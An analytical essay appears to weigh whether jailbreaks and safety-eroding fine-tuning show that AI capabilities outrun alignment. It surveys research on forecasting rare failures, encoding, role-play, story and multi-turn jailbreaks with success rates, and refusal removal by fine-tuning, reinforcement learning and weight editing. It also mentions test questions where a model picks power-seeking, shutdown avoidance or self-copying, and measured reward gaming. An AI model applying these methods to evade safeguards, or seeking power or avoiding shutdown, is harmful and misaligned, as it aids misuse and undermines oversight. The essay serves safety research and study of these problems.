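A developer estimating a model's failure rate before release can test only a small fraction of the requests the model will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to extrapolate from the small test to the large deployment. They assign each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular unwanted behaviour. A test in which the model never misbehaves is still informative, because some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

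Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values, and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory suggests that the upper end of this plot should be close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries shows how risk grows between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries. The extended line forecasts the risk at the top 0.001%, which corresponds to the worst query expected among 100,000.

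Most of their experiments concern misuse. They had a language model write requests for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. The model did not adapt its queries to the answers, so they resemble the blind attempts above rather than a guided search. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

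In another experiment, closer to spontaneous failure, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular job. The prompts assigned Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary roles in fields such as sales or medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Across all questions, forecasts from a small test of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasting matters most when no prompt in the small test made the bad choice more likely than not. On those questions, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues warn that such answers may not reflect what a model does when it isn't choosing from a list.

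The forecasts assume that the test and the deployment draw from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift. They also considered deployments no more than a thousand times larger than the test. So they can forecast only the result of asking many more questions of the same kind. In their view, searching for failures directly can turn up cases "too rare to ever come up in practice" and can also miss real problems by looking in the wrong place.

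Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecast on real user prompts labeled for toxicity. The risk was the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method underestimates risk whenever deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred.

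Better statistics may not solve this. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs is little evidence of its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from the common inputs can work. They propose training the model to fail more predictably instead, and had some success in a password game and a simulated grid with traps. The difficulty is more serious for the claim that capabilities outrun alignment, because the inputs that matter to that claim come from situations that don't exist yet and so are absent from today's data.

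OpenAI tested a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last answer and let the new model write it. The share of bad answers is their forecast of the failure rate after release. They compared this forecast with OpenAI's existing tests, which use hand-picked real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The existing tests did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

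That directly measures the gap between hard cases and ordinary ones, although difficult prompts aren't the same as jailbreaks. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of reward gaming per 100,000 conversations, when the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. And a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

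Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors to an imperfect imitation of the software around the model. Changes in what users asked from one release to the next mattered much less. This is convenient for OpenAI, but it also means that the method did well partly because users' requests barely changed. The thesis that capabilities outrun alignment is about cases where those requests change a great deal.

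### What Wolf and colleagues prove

People who think that jailbreaks reveal something deep about alignment sometimes cite a theorem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt exists that will make a well-behaved model behave badly. The assumptions are as follows:

- A scoring rule gives every sentence a value between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some type of behaviour, such as politeness.
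- The model's output is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. The weight α may be tiny but must be above zero.
- The average score of the bad component is at most γ, a negative number, whatever prompt comes before.
- The components stay distinguishable. In text that the bad component produces, each further sentence is more probable under that component than under the good one, by an average log ratio of more than β.

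Under these assumptions, for any small number ε, some prompt lowers the average score of the model's next sentence to below γ + ε. A prompt of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences is long enough.

In the proof, a prompt made of sentences typical of the bad component is evidence that the bad component is writing. Each sentence multiplies the odds of this by about e^β, so the odds grow exponentially and soon outweigh even a very small α. For example, if α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only one more sentence.

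Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They couldn't separate out the model's real components, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used text it generated as the prompt. The original model began to misbehave after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted. This gives the theory some support, but it doesn't establish that real models meet all the assumptions. The theory requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt, which is a strong assumption.

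In the theorem, an average score approaches γ. If γ is −0.5, the theorem allows a model that produces the worst possible sentence three quarters of the time and a perfect one the rest of the time. It also doesn't cover any particular output, such as one specific dangerous recipe. A commenter on the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* claimed that Wolf and colleagues had proved a stronger result, that some prompt can bring any behaviour with a probability above zero arbitrarily close to certainty. The commenter withdrew the claim after rereading the paper.

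Another commenter objected that the existence of a bad input doesn't make defence hopeless. Every password-protected system has an input that opens it, and the system is secure if that input is too hard to find. This seems right as a reply to the claim that nobody can fix jailbreaks, although the Llama experiment suggests that bad inputs are easy to find for some models. Wolf and colleagues themselves suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard.

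The more important limit for the thesis is that the theorem does not include q. It proves that certain prompts exist, but not how often anyone would write one without trying. Wolf and colleagues extend it to show, under a further assumption, that most sufficiently long prompts *drawn from the bad component* will work, but ordinary users don't draw their messages from there. By the same reasoning about odds, text typical of the good component makes the bad one less likely. Wolf and colleagues find that in conversations, an attacker has to write more to overcome the model's own good answers.

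Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training may improve ordinary behaviour while making attacks easier. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the safety-trained Llama than for the model before that training, which suggests that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. Suppose, again for illustration, that training lowers α from one in a hundred to one in a million and raises β from 1 to 5. With ε at 0.1, the length of prompt that suffices for an attack falls from nine sentences to four, even though the bad component is 10,000 times rarer.

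### How far a successful attack should move a belief

The forum post argues that jailbreaks are evidence for inner misalignment, meaning that a model has learned a goal other than the one its developers trained for. Refusing to help with obvious serious harm is a simple rule that appears throughout the training data, and companies have strong reasons to make sure models follow it. The post reasons that if alignment were easy, models should follow this rule reliably, but jailbreaks keep getting them to break it.

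We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much such evidence should count. The odds on a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that was nearly certain either way has a ratio close to 1, so it changes the odds little.

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers would succeed against today's models with probability 0.99 if the thesis is true and 0.9 if it is false. The ratio is 1.1, so a successful attack should move someone who gave the thesis a 50% chance to about 52%. Further jailbreaks of the same kind add even less, because once one attack has worked, most people expect the next one to work too, whatever they think of the thesis. If each were independent evidence, ten successful attacks would raise the 50% to about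 72%.

The post in effect argues that 0.9 is too high a probability for attacks succeeding if the thesis is false. If that probability were 0.3, the likelihood ratio would be 3.3 and the belief would rise from 50% to about 77%. A high probability is defensible because search can find failures even in very reliable systems, as the linear classifier and the two imaginary models illustrate. But many jailbreaks are so crude that a model which had learned the rule well should resist them, which supports a lower probability. The effort an attack took is therefore better evidence than whether it eventually worked.

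With the original figures, a model that withstood every attack would be much more informative than one that gave way. The probability of a model withstanding every attack would be 0.01 if the thesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, so seeing this would lower belief in the thesis from 50% to about 9%. Soares would probably reject the 0.01, because he expects models to do well on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. An unprovoked failure in a new situation could also be informative. If the thesis made such a failure three times as likely, seeing one would raise belief from 50% to 75%, provided that nobody had searched through thousands of situations to find it.

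## Jailbreak experiments and what they are taken to show

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave a widely used explanation of why jailbreaks work. They described two weaknesses in safety training, mismatched generalization and competing objectives, and used them to design attacks on the leading chatbots of early 2023. Mismatched generalization closely resembles the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, but competing objectives has a different cause. The most successful attacks exploited both weaknesses at once.

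### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. Their clearest example is a standard computer encoding that turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits that looks meaningless to a person. GPT-4 had probably learned the encoding in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it. Its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form, so the model sometimes answered them.

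This is a small example of capabilities outrunning alignment, because the model's ability carried over to a new domain and its safety training didn't. But an attacker chose the domain, whereas in the thesis the AI's own abilities take it there. Also, the model failed to carry over a habit of refusing rather than a goal.

A model has competing objectives when the things developers trained it to do conflict. A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. An attacker can word a request so that a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model may then comply even though its safety training covers the request.

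Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximizes. They take the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, the quantity is:

J = r − λD + κL

Here r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and L measures how well it still predicts pretraining text. The constants λ and κ are the weights on D and L. Training therefore gives up some safety to keep the model close to its earlier version.

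If we ignore L, the ideal result of this training has a simple form. Take one harmful answer and one refusal to the same request. Let R₀ be the probability of the harmful answer divided by that of the refusal before training, and let g be the amount by which the refusal scores higher. After training, the ratio is:

R = R₀ × e^(−g/λ)

If g is 10λ and the earlier model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the harmful one about once in 22,000 tries. In a case of competing objectives, an attacker might find a wording for which the earlier model was a million times more likely to comply than to refuse. R then becomes about 45, so the trained model complies 98% of the time, even though the reward model still scores the refusal higher by the same margin. In mismatched generalization, the earlier model's odds are still even, but training never covered this kind of input,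 so the effect of g disappears and the trained model complies half the time.

The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the ideal result, but the example shows why the two problems may need different remedies. Broader safety data could restore the missing preference for a new kind of input, but it would not remove a conflict built into J. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to teach human values from pretraining onwards.

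Yudkowsky's argument about trained exceptions also involves a conflict, but it is between the rule and the system's own aims. In jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives, the developers trained both objectives into the model, and the attacker makes them conflict. The success of such an attack is not evidence that capabilities have generalized further than safety.

### What GPT-4 and Claude did

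Wei and colleagues first tested the models on 32 harmful requests. Half were examples OpenAI had published when it evaluated GPT-4, and the rest came from a collection Anthropic had used to probe its own models. Examples like these had informed the safety training, so the models should have been well prepared. The researchers tried 30 jailbreak methods and judged by hand whether the model refused, answered on topic or responded unclearly. They did not score how accurate or useful the answers were.

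| What the attacker did | GPT-4 complied | Claude v1.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 3% | 0% |
| Encoded the request | 9% | 0% |
| Encoded the request and asked for an encoded answer | 34% | 38% |
| Used a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Used the combination of methods that worked best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| Used whichever of 28 attacks worked on that request | 100% | 100% |

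They then tested the three best attacks on 317 new requests written by GPT-4, none of which GPT-4 or Claude would answer when asked plainly. They didn't look at these requests until they had collected the data, to avoid designing attacks around them. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

The strongest attacks exploited both weaknesses, so these high figures do not measure how badly safety training failed to generalize. Encoding only the request, which is the purest test of mismatched generalization, raised GPT-4's harmful answers from one in 32 to three in 32 and left Claude's at zero. Asking for an encoded answer as well had a much larger effect. Wei and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written, which an encoding disguises.

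Claude's reaction to role play is better evidence that the training was shallow. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and the role-play prompt that worked on GPT-4 three times out of four never worked on Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same kind of role play. It seems to have learned to avoid the role-play format as much as the harmful content, and it remained vulnerable to attacks that used other formats.

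The older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding. It complied with 3% of the encoded requests and gave unclear answers to 91%, while GPT-4 understood them and complied with 34%. In this case, greater ability created the weakness, as one would expect if capabilities outrun alignment. But the role-play prompt worked more often on the older model, succeeding on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% to GPT-4. The two models differ in more than ability, but the comparison doesn't support a simple rule that more capable models are easier to jailbreak.

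Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a company screens requests with a weaker model that can't read an encoding, encoded requests will get through. They expected the problem to grow, since developers can't easily anticipate which abilities a larger model will acquire. They had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they could confirm their two explanations only indirectly.

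### From nonsense strings to ordinary requests

Jailbreaks range from text unlike anything a person would write to messages that could pass as innocent. The more ordinary a successful jailbreak looks, the better evidence it is of how a model might fail without an attacker.

Jailbreaks at one extreme are strings of near-nonsense that a program has optimized using a model's internal calculations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) puts the success rate of such attacks above 80%. The strings can also work on other models, although the newest models resist them better. No ordinary user would type one by accident, so their success is almost no evidence about unprovoked failure.

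Attacks that change a request's style are closer to normal writing. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues hid harmful requests in short cyberpunk stories and asked models to analyse the stories (*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, 2026). Each attack was a single message, not adapted to any particular model. The researchers tested 26 models, most released in 2025, from nine developers, and the attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time on average. In the team's earlier study, requests rewritten as verse had succeeded 62% of the time on 25 of the same models.

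Results varied widely between developers. The stories worked about 91% of the time on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, 87% on Google's and 47.5% on Anthropic's. They worked least often on Claude Haiku 4.5, about a third of the time. All the leading companies build their guardrails with the same basic techniques, according to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), which would help to explain why one attack works on so many products. Bisconti told The Spokesman-Review that nearly any change of style will work and that verse is only one example.

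The 71.3% average may be too high for a typical story, however. The team wrote 40 stories, but its breakdown by type of harm gives that same figure as the overall result for the ten most effective prompts. Three of the tested language models judged the answers, though people checked a sample.

The attacks worked 95% of the time for requests about manipulation and about half the time for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers do more safety training on weapons, though they add that instructions for manipulating people also fit more easily into a story. If the extra training explains the difference, it partly carried over to a form of request it had probably never covered. That would mean safety training generalizes to some extent, and more so when there is more of it.

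Verse tended to work better on larger models, as one might expect from mismatched generalization, but the stories worked about equally well on models of all sizes. Even the models that refused rarely pointed out the harmful content, so Bisconti and colleagues suspect that they refused out of general caution and had not recognized the attack.

Attacks that use poems or stories are fairly natural in form, since people do write poems and ask for help with stories, but their content isn't natural, because an innocent user has no reason to hide a weapon recipe in a plot. Changing the tense or language of a request alters it much less. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* lists putting a request in the past tense as one trick, and a historian might phrase a question that way. The rare-language requests that Deng and colleagues tested are similarly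 close to ordinary use.

Some attacks consist entirely of ordinary-looking messages. In one well-known type, the attacker starts with an innocent subject and moves towards a harmful one over several turns. The attack is hard to detect because each message seems harmless on its own. Shida and colleagues put its success rate above 70%. Ren and colleagues use the term "natural distribution shifts" for a related weakness, in which seemingly harmless questions on subjects connected with a harmful one get past the safeguards.

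Jailbreaks that use a series of questions are the most relevant to spontaneous failure, because a curious user could ask the same questions in the same order. But an attacker plans the questions and can start again when the attack fails, so its success rate doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary conversations.

Sometimes an attacker and an innocent user could send the same text. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, gives the example of a student who, to rehearse a debate, asks a chatbot to argue one side of a morally charged question without hedging. An attacker can use such a request to obtain a hateful speech, and an honest student might get the same speech without wanting it. Here, the result of the attack is direct evidence about ordinary use, although people may disagree about whether a one-sided debating speech is a failure.

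Even the most natural-sounding jailbreak usually tests whether a model will refuse to help someone else carry out a harmful aim. Models acting as agents sometimes fail that test when the request is stated plainly, without a jailbreak. The claim that capabilities outrun alignment is about harm that nobody requested, so writing jailbreak prompts more realistically makes the experiments only somewhat more relevant to it.

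### Familiar tricks in a new combination

Shida and colleagues tested whether safety training that resists known tricks also resists combinations of them. They wrote ten requests in each of seven categories of harm and tried them on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. A single trick succeeded 14.3% of the time, and three together succeeded 71.4%. The researchers see this as support for mismatched generalization, because the model had learned to handle the tricks separately but not in combination.

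The evidence for this is thin. The rates are exactly one seventh and five sevenths, and the results list how many categories each method broke, so the rates probably count categories rather than individual requests. The comparison also tests only one of the three tricks on its own, so it doesn't show how well the model resisted each of the other two. One pair of tricks did as well as all three together.

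Shida and colleagues, who work for a security company, offer a second explanation, that several demanding tasks at once leave the model with too little capacity to reason about safety. That would be a limit on competence, and it could affect a busy agent with long instructions even if nobody meant to overload it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues similarly surrounded harmful requests with unrelated ones, and got harmful answers 44% of the time from GPT-4 and 47% from Claude. They classed this as mismatched generalization. Varying the workload while keeping the form of the request familiar could separate the explanations, but neither experiment did this.

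Whichever explanation is right, developers can't train against every combination, since twenty tricks can be combined in more than a million ways. The defence has to generalize from examples. Siddiqui and colleagues note that models trained against particular attacks often remain vulnerable to new ones, sometimes even to the same attack with minor settings changed. This is good evidence that defences against attackers generalize poorly, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody is looking for a combination that the training missed.

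### Whether a jailbroken model has the wrong goals

The post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* calls jailbreaks a case of goal misgeneralization. It considers only plainly terrible requests, such as help with making a nerve agent. No human rater marked such an answer as good, so the training signal favored the right behavior. The model can also recognize that the request is wrong, and according to the post it apparently still does so while complying. The post concludes that safety training taught the model to refuse in response to narrow cues rather than to follow the rule against helping people cause serious harm.

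One of Wei and colleagues' attacks gives some support to the claim that capabilities outrun alignment. The attack used GPT-4 to pick out the words that marked a request as harmful, so that the attacker could disguise them, and it worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 clearly had the knowledge needed to recognize the harm. But the fact that it can use this knowledge when asked to find suspicious words doesn't prove that it was using it while it answered the disguised request.

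Narrow cues could also explain Claude's refusal of harmless role play. It is less clear that a wrong goal is involved, because a jailbroken chatbot answers a question and then refuses the next user who asks the same question plainly. These experiments don't show an aim that lasts beyond the prompt.

Some people would call jailbreaks a failure of robustness rather than alignment. The post argues in a footnote that this doesn't fit models which seem to know the rule and break it anyway. But a model could know a rule, follow it almost everywhere and still break it on a few inputs that someone worked hard to find. A better reply is that many jailbreaks are too crude to have taken much work to find.

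Millière reaches a similar conclusion without relying on goals. He defines alignment purely by behaviour, so he can leave open whether a model has values. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms sometimes conflict. People can usually resolve such a conflict by thinking about which norm matters more in the situation. For example, someone may decide that preventing a serious accident matters more than keeping a promise, even though the promise still counts. Millière argues that a language model can't weigh norms like this and instead follows whichever trained disposition the wording of the request activates most strongly. He calls this shallow alignment, and he thinks models with explicit reasoning have not overcome it.

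His argument about misuse is strong, but it supports the thesis less than it seems to. He thinks attacks that exploit conflicts between norms are the most effective and the hardest to prevent, and these conflicts are close to what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. If he is right, the most powerful jailbreaks depend mainly on the weakness that has least to do with generalization. He also thinks the models lack an ability, the capacity to deliberate about norms. If he is right about that, progress in reasoning could eventually improve alignment, though he thinks it hasn't done so yet.

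Millière and Wei et al. agree that safety training makes models less likely to misbehave in normal use, although they report that it works poorly against attacks.

### Deceived models and other characters

A jailbroken model may have good values but have been deceived. A commenter on the forum post defends this view with an old jailbreak in which a grieving user asks the model to recite a dangerous recipe as a grandmother used to. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, so repeating it would do no further harm and might be a comfort. On this reading, the model made a reasonable moral choice based on false information. Another commenter compares the model to the boy in the novel *Ender's Game* who destroys an alien planet in a battle that adults have told him is a simulation.

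The commenter who defends the deceived model also argues that such stories are evidence of good values, because a moral excuse can work only on a model that responds at least somewhat to moral reasons.

One reply in the discussion is that we would still blame someone who was talked into murder knowing full well it was wrong. Millière answers more specifically that the student's debate request would create a conflict between helping and avoiding harm even if the student were real, so the model's mistake isn't believing a false story. He adds that models can easily say, when asked, that a weapon recipe told as a bedtime story is strange. This last point is weaker, because many fraud victims could, if asked, say that the story they were told was absurd, but nobody asks and they don't think of it themselves.

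Attacks that contain no story, such as encoded requests and optimized strings of nonsense, are better evidence because they give the model no reason to comply. The commenter who argues that jailbroken models are deceived also concedes that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak makes it much less effective. If moral reasons had persuaded the model, the same reasons in other words should work about as well. Deception therefore explains only some jailbreaks. In those cases, the fault is gullibility, which better judgement could reduce. The same commenter says that most modern models would no longer be fooled by the grandmother story.

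That commenter also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a language model is aligned, because a model can produce many characters, or personas, and only a persona can have aims. The question would be like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, a role-play jailbreak replaces the usual helpful assistant with a character who has no scruples, but does not make the assistant itself any less aligned.

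The post's author replied that users need the whole system to be safe, whichever persona is answering. If alignment were easy, the author argued, developers should be able to train a good persona and make it dominant enough to withstand realistic attacks. The author sees jailbreaks as strong evidence that developers haven't made the assistant persona dominant enough, and as weaker evidence that the persona itself is flawed. The commenter largely agreed about dominance and pointed to research on stabilizing the default persona by monitoring the model as it runs.

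This reply seems right, but it is compatible with a narrower version of the persona view. That view can't explain every jailbreak, since Claude v1.3 resisted the role-play prompt completely and still failed against other attacks. But it does identify a way a model could fail without an attacker. The commenter says the assistant persona can also slip during long emotional conversations with people in poor mental health. If ordinary conversation can cause the same change that attackers cause on purpose, then role-play jailbreaks show a failure that can also happen spontaneously. Studies of ordinary use are needed to find out how often it does.

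### Who controls a jailbroken model

In *AI is easy to control*, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that it makes no sense to cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. The developer trains the model to behave in one way, and then a user writes a prompt that makes it behave in another. The model typically obeys whoever acted last. On this view, the change in behavior comes from the user's control rather than from a tendency within the model.

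The developer wanted a model that would refuse harmful requests no matter what anyone typed. If a user can defeat that aim with a little effort, the developer has lost control of the model to that user. For a company that has to prevent misuse, that failure is decisive, even though a human is still in control.

Pope and Belrose's point still holds as an objection to using jailbreaks as evidence for the thesis. A model that follows the latest prompt is not resisting human control in pursuit of its own aims. If anything, it is too easily controlled. But if the latest text influences a model as strongly as they describe, its behaviour might also change without anyone intending it. An agent on a long task reads web pages, error messages and its own earlier notes, and any of these might change what it does.

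In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes makes a different objection, that much of their essay treats facts about today's language models as evidence about all powerful future AI. Pope and Belrose argue, for instance, that developers have full control over what an AI perceives. Byrnes answers that a person can lie in bed staring into space and work out something important about string theory. If a future AI can do the same, controlling its inputs will give developers much less control over its thoughts. He is thinking of a system that keeps learning as it works, as a brain does, so earlier tests may no longer describe it.

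Byrnes's objection applies to both optimists and pessimists. If future AI works very differently from a chatbot, we can't take any reassurance from how easily people steer chatbots, or much warning from how easily people jailbreak them. If future AI resembles today's models, he finds many of the optimistic arguments and some of the pessimistic ones plausible, and he doesn't try to settle the matter.

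### Adversarial alignment and hard limits

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial alignment" for the extent to which a model stays aligned when a user deliberately constructs the worst inputs they can find. A model might lack adversarial alignment and still behave well with ordinary users, just as a good employee might be easy for a professional con artist to deceive. This dispute often blurs that distinction. A successful jailbreak establishes that a model lacks adversarial alignment, but not how well it is aligned otherwise.

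The distinction between attacks and unprovoked failures holds up well, but jailbreaks are still relevant. If a model fails when a user merely changes the tense of a request, users who mean no harm may trigger the same failure.

Siddiqui and colleagues propose instead that developers treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. They define alignment as following human intentions and values, which depend on context. A description of a crime may be suitable for a class but not elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would set limits that apply in every context. For example, a model would never give detailed guidance on making a pathogen more lethal, whatever reason the user offered.

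On this view, many jailbreaks work because developers wanted an absolute ban but tried to get it from training that teaches models to be sensitive to context. That would explain why excuses work so often, without assuming that the model has a hidden goal. It explains the encoded requests and nonsense strings less well, because they add no context that would make the answer acceptable.

One objection that Siddiqui and colleagues answer is that a fully aligned model would respect the limits by itself, making separate controls unnecessary. They reply that judgement based on context will always give attackers something to reframe, so developers need a firm barrier as well. This reply is convincing for present models but less so for a perfectly aligned one, which would presumably recognize that teaching a class doesn't require instructions for making a virus deadlier.

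The second objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to remove without damaging useful abilities. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that it is still worth making dangerous knowledge harder to extract, because most attackers have limited resources. They recommend several layers of protection: choosing the training data, changing the model's weights or internal activity, and checking requests, answers and actions while the system runs. This reply holds for misuse, but it is less help against spontaneous failures, which involve no attacker to deter.

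The proposal also has a difficulty that is closer to what the thesis describes than most jailbreaks are. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model may combine harmless facts it still has to rebuild knowledge that its developers removed. Its general reasoning would then get around a limit that applied only to particular pieces of knowledge. An attacker could encourage this, but a model working on a legitimate problem in virology might also do it without being asked.

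## Safety lost through further training, on purpose and by accident

Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour towards everyone who uses it afterwards. Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, while others weaken them by accident when trying to improve the model at maths or customer service. These accidents matter more than the attacks for the claim that capabilities outrun alignment.

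### From harmful data to harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues compared deliberate and accidental damage to safety in the same models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on several datasets, then gave them 330 harmful requests based on uses the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

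| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| Harmless-looking conversations that give the model a new, obedient identity | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

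For the two attacks, the table gives the highest rate each model reached. The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system prompt.

Ten harmful examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 to 88.8%. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had generalized from a few cases of compliance to many kinds of harmful requests. The identity data contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools Qi and colleagues tried flagged it, so screening the training data for harmful content would not have stopped that attack.

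Training on Alpaca and Dolly did less damage, but nobody was attacking the model in those cases. In every run on harmless data, the model complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those topics less thoroughly.

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training on data in which every request gets a helpful answer may make it favor helpfulness over caution. They also warn that an attacker could search through harmless data sets for the one that does the most damage. This would count as adversarial removal because the attacker chose the data to cause that damage.

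### Three ways to remove refusals

Attackers can remove refusals in several ways, and the resulting models differ more than is apparent from their answers to harmful requests. *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three methods on two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The first was supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate harmful answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a higher reward for more harmful ones. The third was a direct edit of the weights to suppress the internal direction that Arditi and colleagues had linked to refusal.

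All three routes produced models that scored between about 4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. Kabir and Tiganj then measured what else had changed. They tested general abilities, including school maths. In a self-audit, they had each model judge harmful requests instead of answering them, by asking whether a request broke safety policy, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether a helpful answer would give usable harmful guidance. Finally, they added a reminder to reflect on safety before answering.

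| | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen (originally 71%) | 9% | 69% | 69% |
| School maths, Llama (originally 85%) | 1% | 82% | 84% |
| Self-audit | Collapsed | Close to the original model | Weaker in Qwen, close to the original in Llama |
| Harmfulness before and after the reminder, Qwen | 4.54 → 4.29 | 4.99 → 1.53 | Moderate fall |
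| Harmfulness before and after the reminder, Llama | 4.83 → 4.78 | 4.98 → 2.56 | Larger fall than in Qwen |

The models trained with reinforcement learning could still identify a harmful request and state that a safe assistant should refuse it, but they complied when asked directly. A reminder restored many of their refusals. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reinforcement learning leaves the model's knowledge of harm in place and changes how the model acts on it. When they restored the original refusal direction inside the models, the edited models largely recovered, those trained with reinforcement learning partly recovered, and those from supervised training did not.

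The reminder isn't a neutral test, because it raises the question of whether a safe assistant would refuse, which could prompt a very obedient model to refuse. The models from supervised training didn't respond to the same reminder, but this doesn't show that retained knowledge makes the difference, because those models had also lost most of their ability to follow instructions. On a standard test of that ability, Qwen fell from 69% to 25% and Llama from 60% to 24%. Their poor self-audits and lack of response to the reminder may therefore come from general damage rather than a specific loss of moral knowledge.

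The reinforcement learning result is more reliable because those models kept most of their abilities. It shows that a model can identify a request as harmful and still comply. Soares's argument depends on a similar gap between understanding what people want and acting on it. But the researchers created this gap by rewarding harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show that one would develop on its own.

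Compliance also spread beyond the training examples. When Kabir and Tiganj rewarded harmful answers in a single category, such as deception, the models became compliant across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6. Fine-tuning models on insecure code has a similarly broad effect.

### Harmless training in newer models

The accidental loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found also occurs in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, though less than harmful data did. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that longer training on maths or code gradually made models less safe, and that existing defences slowed the decline but did not stop it. Qi and colleagues found that longer training did not always reduce safety further, so the effect of duration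 probably depends on the model and the data.

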